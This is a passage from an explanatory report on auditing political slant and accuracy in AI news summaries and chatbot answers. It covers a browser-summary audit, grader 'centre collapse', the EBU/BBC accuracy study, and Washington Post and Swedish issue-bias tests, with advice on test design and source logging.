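| Pro-Republican | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
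| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |

Xia and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry comes at least partly from the articles. They read 20 of them, five from each row, along with the 60 summaries, and arrived at two explanations.

One possible explanation, that praise is easier to neutralize than criticism, accounts for only a small part of the gap. Praise often lies in framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary can drop, whereas criticism is often the substance of the article. If this were generally true, summaries would soften praise of Democrats much more often than criticism of them, but the rates are 34.9 percent for praise and 33.3 percent for criticism, with no difference at all in Edge or Comet. A regression that adjusts for topic, outlet and length finds a moderate difference for Democrats in Chrome, but the difference for Republicans is far larger in all three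 browsers.

The other explanation is that criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in articles that praise Republicans, so a summary can easily leave it out. Criticism of Republicans tends to be the main theme. In support, Xia and colleagues report that 27 percent of anti-Democratic articles are also pro-Republican, while 14 percent of anti-Republican articles are also pro-Democratic.

Simple algebra shows how much this overlap could explain. Let *m* be the rate at which summaries soften the criticism in mixed articles, which also praise the other party, and *p* the rate for articles that only criticize. If both rates are the same for both parties, then:

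0.27*m* + 0.73*p* = 0.333 (criticism of Democrats)

0.14*m* + 0.86*p* = 0.226 (criticism of Republicans)

For the overlap to explain the whole gap, summaries would have to soften the criticism in 93 percent of mixed articles (*m* = 0.93) and only 11 percent of the others (*p* = 0.11), which is hard to believe. The explanation could still be partly right, because criticism of Democrats can be a side theme in an article that doesn't praise Republicans, and the 27 percent figure would not include those cases. But 20 articles are too few to establish this.

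The table suggests two asymmetries. Only Edge softened praise of Republicans much more often than praise of Democrats, by 53 to 37 percent. In this case, Xia and colleagues accept that the browser may be biased. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones. Comet reported that one article argues that blaming Trump is misleading, while Edge wrote that the article discusses whether Trump is responsible. Comet's version serves the reader better because it attributes the claim, whereas Edge's milder version hides the author's position.

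The other asymmetry is that all three browsers softened criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans. This may be partly because the news of the period included Trump's criminal trial, and even a flat summary of a conviction reads as negative. In the regression, articles about Trump's legal cases were the least likely of any topic to get a summary with a softer stance on Republicans. Swapping the parties in a story would be a better test than reading more articles. If summaries still preserve more criticism of Republicans when the two versions differ only in party, the subject matter can't be the cause. The stories should involve little-known officials, since a model may recognise a famous case despite the changed names.

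### Centre collapse

If an audit finds that most summaries are neutral, the summarizer may be good, or the grader may be calling nearly everything neutral. Kennedy and colleagues found signs of this grading problem in models released up to late 2025. They asked nine models to label 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. The articles were divided equally among AllSides' three labels, so guessing would be correct a third of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was correct 48 percent of the time, and GPT-5 was correct 47.5 percent of the time. All the commercial models chose "centre" too often, which the paper calls centre collapse.

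The nine models then summarized 1,000 other articles in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro labeled the results. The table gives the share of summaries with the intended label, which for faithful summaries is the label of the original article:

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
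| Grok 4 | 44.2% | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8% | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

The faithful summaries scored poorly mostly because Gemini was a weak judge, not because the models had stripped out most of the original slant. When Gemini labeled full articles, its Cohen's kappa against AllSides was 0.205, which with three equally common labels means that it was right about 47 percent of the time. It could hardly do much better on summaries. The drop from about 47 percent to between 41 and 44 percent suggests that little slant was lost in summarizing.

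The same weakness inflates the scores in the centrist column, because a grader that favours "centre" will usually label centrist summaries correctly. It also makes the right-leaning column hard to interpret, since the models may have written weaker right-leaning summaries or Gemini may have been worse at recognising them. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training causes centre collapse, and point to Grok as a less cautious model that wrote more distinctly slanted text. Their experiment compared finished models, so it can't separate the effect of safety training from the effects of the models' many other differences.

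Developers can measure a grader's errors by testing it on summaries with known faults. Suppose a grader catches 45 of 50 deliberately left-leaning summaries but only 25 of 50 right-leaning ones. If a summarizer then produces ten slanted summaries in each direction, the grader will flag about nine of the left-leaning ones and five of the right-leaning ones, making a balanced summarizer look left-leaning. A developer who has measured both catch rates can correct for this.

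### Changes in tone and position

On average, the models in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* changed the sentiment of the source in 21.86 percent of summaries. The rate in the browser audit works out to almost the same, about 21.6 percent, if 34.8 percent of its negative articles became neutral and 8.8 percent of its neutral ones became negative. The agreement is partly luck, because the studies used different material (interviews and reviews versus news) and defined sentiment differently. About four-fifths of the changes in the browser audit made the text less negative, which a single rate of change would not show, but a less negative summary can still keep the source's frame.

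*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* also found that 5.94 percent of summaries drew disproportionately on the beginning of the source. This is harder to judge in news articles, because reporters put what they consider most important first. To test whether a summarizer selects facts by importance or only by position, a developer can move the paragraph about the 12-city study from the end of an article to the beginning and check whether the study then appears in the summary. Two remedies, weighting the parts of the source and controlling how predictable the model's word choices are, reduced both changes in framing and reliance on the opening in small and mid-sized models.

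### Why news chatbots look worse than browsers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of how chatbots answer news questions. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. DW reported that the questions included "Can Trump run for a third term?" and that journalists rated 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

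AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 percent of all answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The EBU and BBC found improvements since an earlier BBC study. These appear to be the latest figures, since the EBU was still citing them when it called for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with chatbots for audiences, although hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism towards any one assistant.

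A failure rate of 45 percent seems irreconcilable with the browsers' 82.8 percent accuracy. But the two studies measured different things:

| | EBU and BBC | Browser audit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question about the news | Summarize one page that is already open |
| Unit | Answers with at least one significant issue | Sentences that the article supports |
| Sourcing | Part of the score | Outside the score |
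| Standard of truth | Journalists' expertise and their own sources | The article |
| Answers from | 2025 | February and March 2026 |

The unit of counting alone makes a big difference. On average, about 73 percent of browser summaries had at least one unsupported sentence. That is higher than the journalists' 45 percent, but many of these faults were trivial, and the journalists counted only significant ones. Contradictions are a closer match for major accuracy problems. In the hand-checked sample, the annotator found 19 contradicted sentences in 90 summaries, so at most 21 percent of the summaries contradicted their source. That is close to the broadcasters' 20 percent, though some of the contradictions were small.

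The tasks also differ in difficulty. An assistant that answers a question has to find reports, judge whether they are current and combine them, and it can fail at each step. A browser already has the article. But a perfect summary of a false article would get full marks in the browser audit, and a knowledgeable journalist would not give it full marks. A summarizer that works from search results should be tested against both standards.

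### ChatGPT in Washington and in Sweden

Two tests from 2026 gave contrasting results for OpenAI's models. The Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) also describes this analysis. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

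In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models before Sweden's September election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and worded each request neutrally, positively and negatively, for a total of 148,302 requests. When the wording was neutral, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced or descriptive on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with nine proposals for Grok and 11 for DeepSeek.

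The Post's instructions explain much of its result. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test and removed the constraints one at a time. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
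| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without fringe questions as well | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step changes the questions, not the model's behaviour, by removing those on which fewer than 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One removed question asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Few Republicans would say yes, so a model's "no" is poor evidence of left-wing bias.

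Most of the one-sidedness disappeared, but the answers still leaned left. A stricter scoring method, which also considered framing, evidence and conclusions, rated 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers in the last condition as at least slightly left of centre, though only 10.5 percent as solidly left. The Post's method would count an answer that presents both sides as balanced even if it favours one, so it can understate a lean as well as exaggerate one.

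A 30-word limit is artificial for a chatbot but normal for a news alert or a search result, so the Post's test may be a fair warning of how models write these when they have room for only one argument. A summarizer that is balanced at 200 words may not be at 30, so a developer should test it at every length it will produce.

The Swedish method's example of a neutral request asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites agreement. This may be why no model mostly opposed any proposal, even though the proposals pointed in different political directions. Such wording also makes GPT's balance more impressive. But the labels record whether a text supports the proposal, not whether it leans left, and up to half the texts on a "neutral" proposal could still take a side. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished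 checking them against human coders.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although the differences between parties weren't statistically significant. The scoring method may partly explain this. The study scored parties at −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal, never at 0. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 throughout, so it would be closest to the party that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree". Closeness to a party can therefore reflect the party's mild answers rather than political sympathy in the model. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes the models as near the middle of Swedish politics, except for Grok. For instance, Grok's texts generally supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while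 the other models' texts averaged close to neutral.

The result depends on the country as well as the method. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an American study with a similar design found all its models closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Support for publicly funded healthcare places a speaker on the left in the United States but is a weak indicator of a Swede's party. A Danish test suggests that the method also matters. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl describes giving chatbots a candidate questionnaire from Denmark's 2022 election, which placed all of them at or to the left of the centre. Denmark's politics resemble Sweden's more than America's, but a questionnaire forces a model to take positions it could avoid in an essay.

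The Post and the Swedish researchers could both be right about what they measured, because GPT can write balanced text when it has space and still favour left-leaning arguments when it has to choose. Neither test had the models summarize an article, so a summarizer needs its own test.

### Which sources the system reads

The fourth comparison matters whenever the summarizer searches for its own material. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. Ninety percent of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 percent contained a factual error, so more than half must have failed for some other reason. The combined figure doesn't separate answers that relied on poor sources from slanted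 answers based on good ones, and a developer would need to fix those problems in different ways.

The developer can separate them by running each story twice, once with a fixed set of reports and once with the system's own search. Suppose 62 percent of panelists on the left and 60 percent on the right approve of the council summary when the model gets all three reports, but 64 and 45 percent approve when it searches for itself. The same model writes the summary in both runs, so the search is the likely cause of the new gap, and further training on neutral wording would do little to close it.

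The search log should record every page the system retrieved, including those it didn't cite. Ten websites that reprint the same wire report should count as one source, or a single account will look like broad agreement. The log should also record pages the system failed to open. If a browser can't read Breitbart, or if the newspapers on one side block AI companies from their sites, the model will start with lopsided material.

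The wording of a search can also change its results. For the council story, the developer can search for "vote to protect immigrant families", "vote to shield illegal immigrants" and "vote to end help for immigration officers", and compare the results. If the first two searches share only two of their ten pages, people on opposite sides will get summaries of different evidence, even if each summary is neutral. The developer should repeat the searches on several days, since results change as a story develops. The developer should also check whether the results include the text of the measure and the 12-city study itself, because a system that reads only descriptions of the study can't detect when they leave out its limits.
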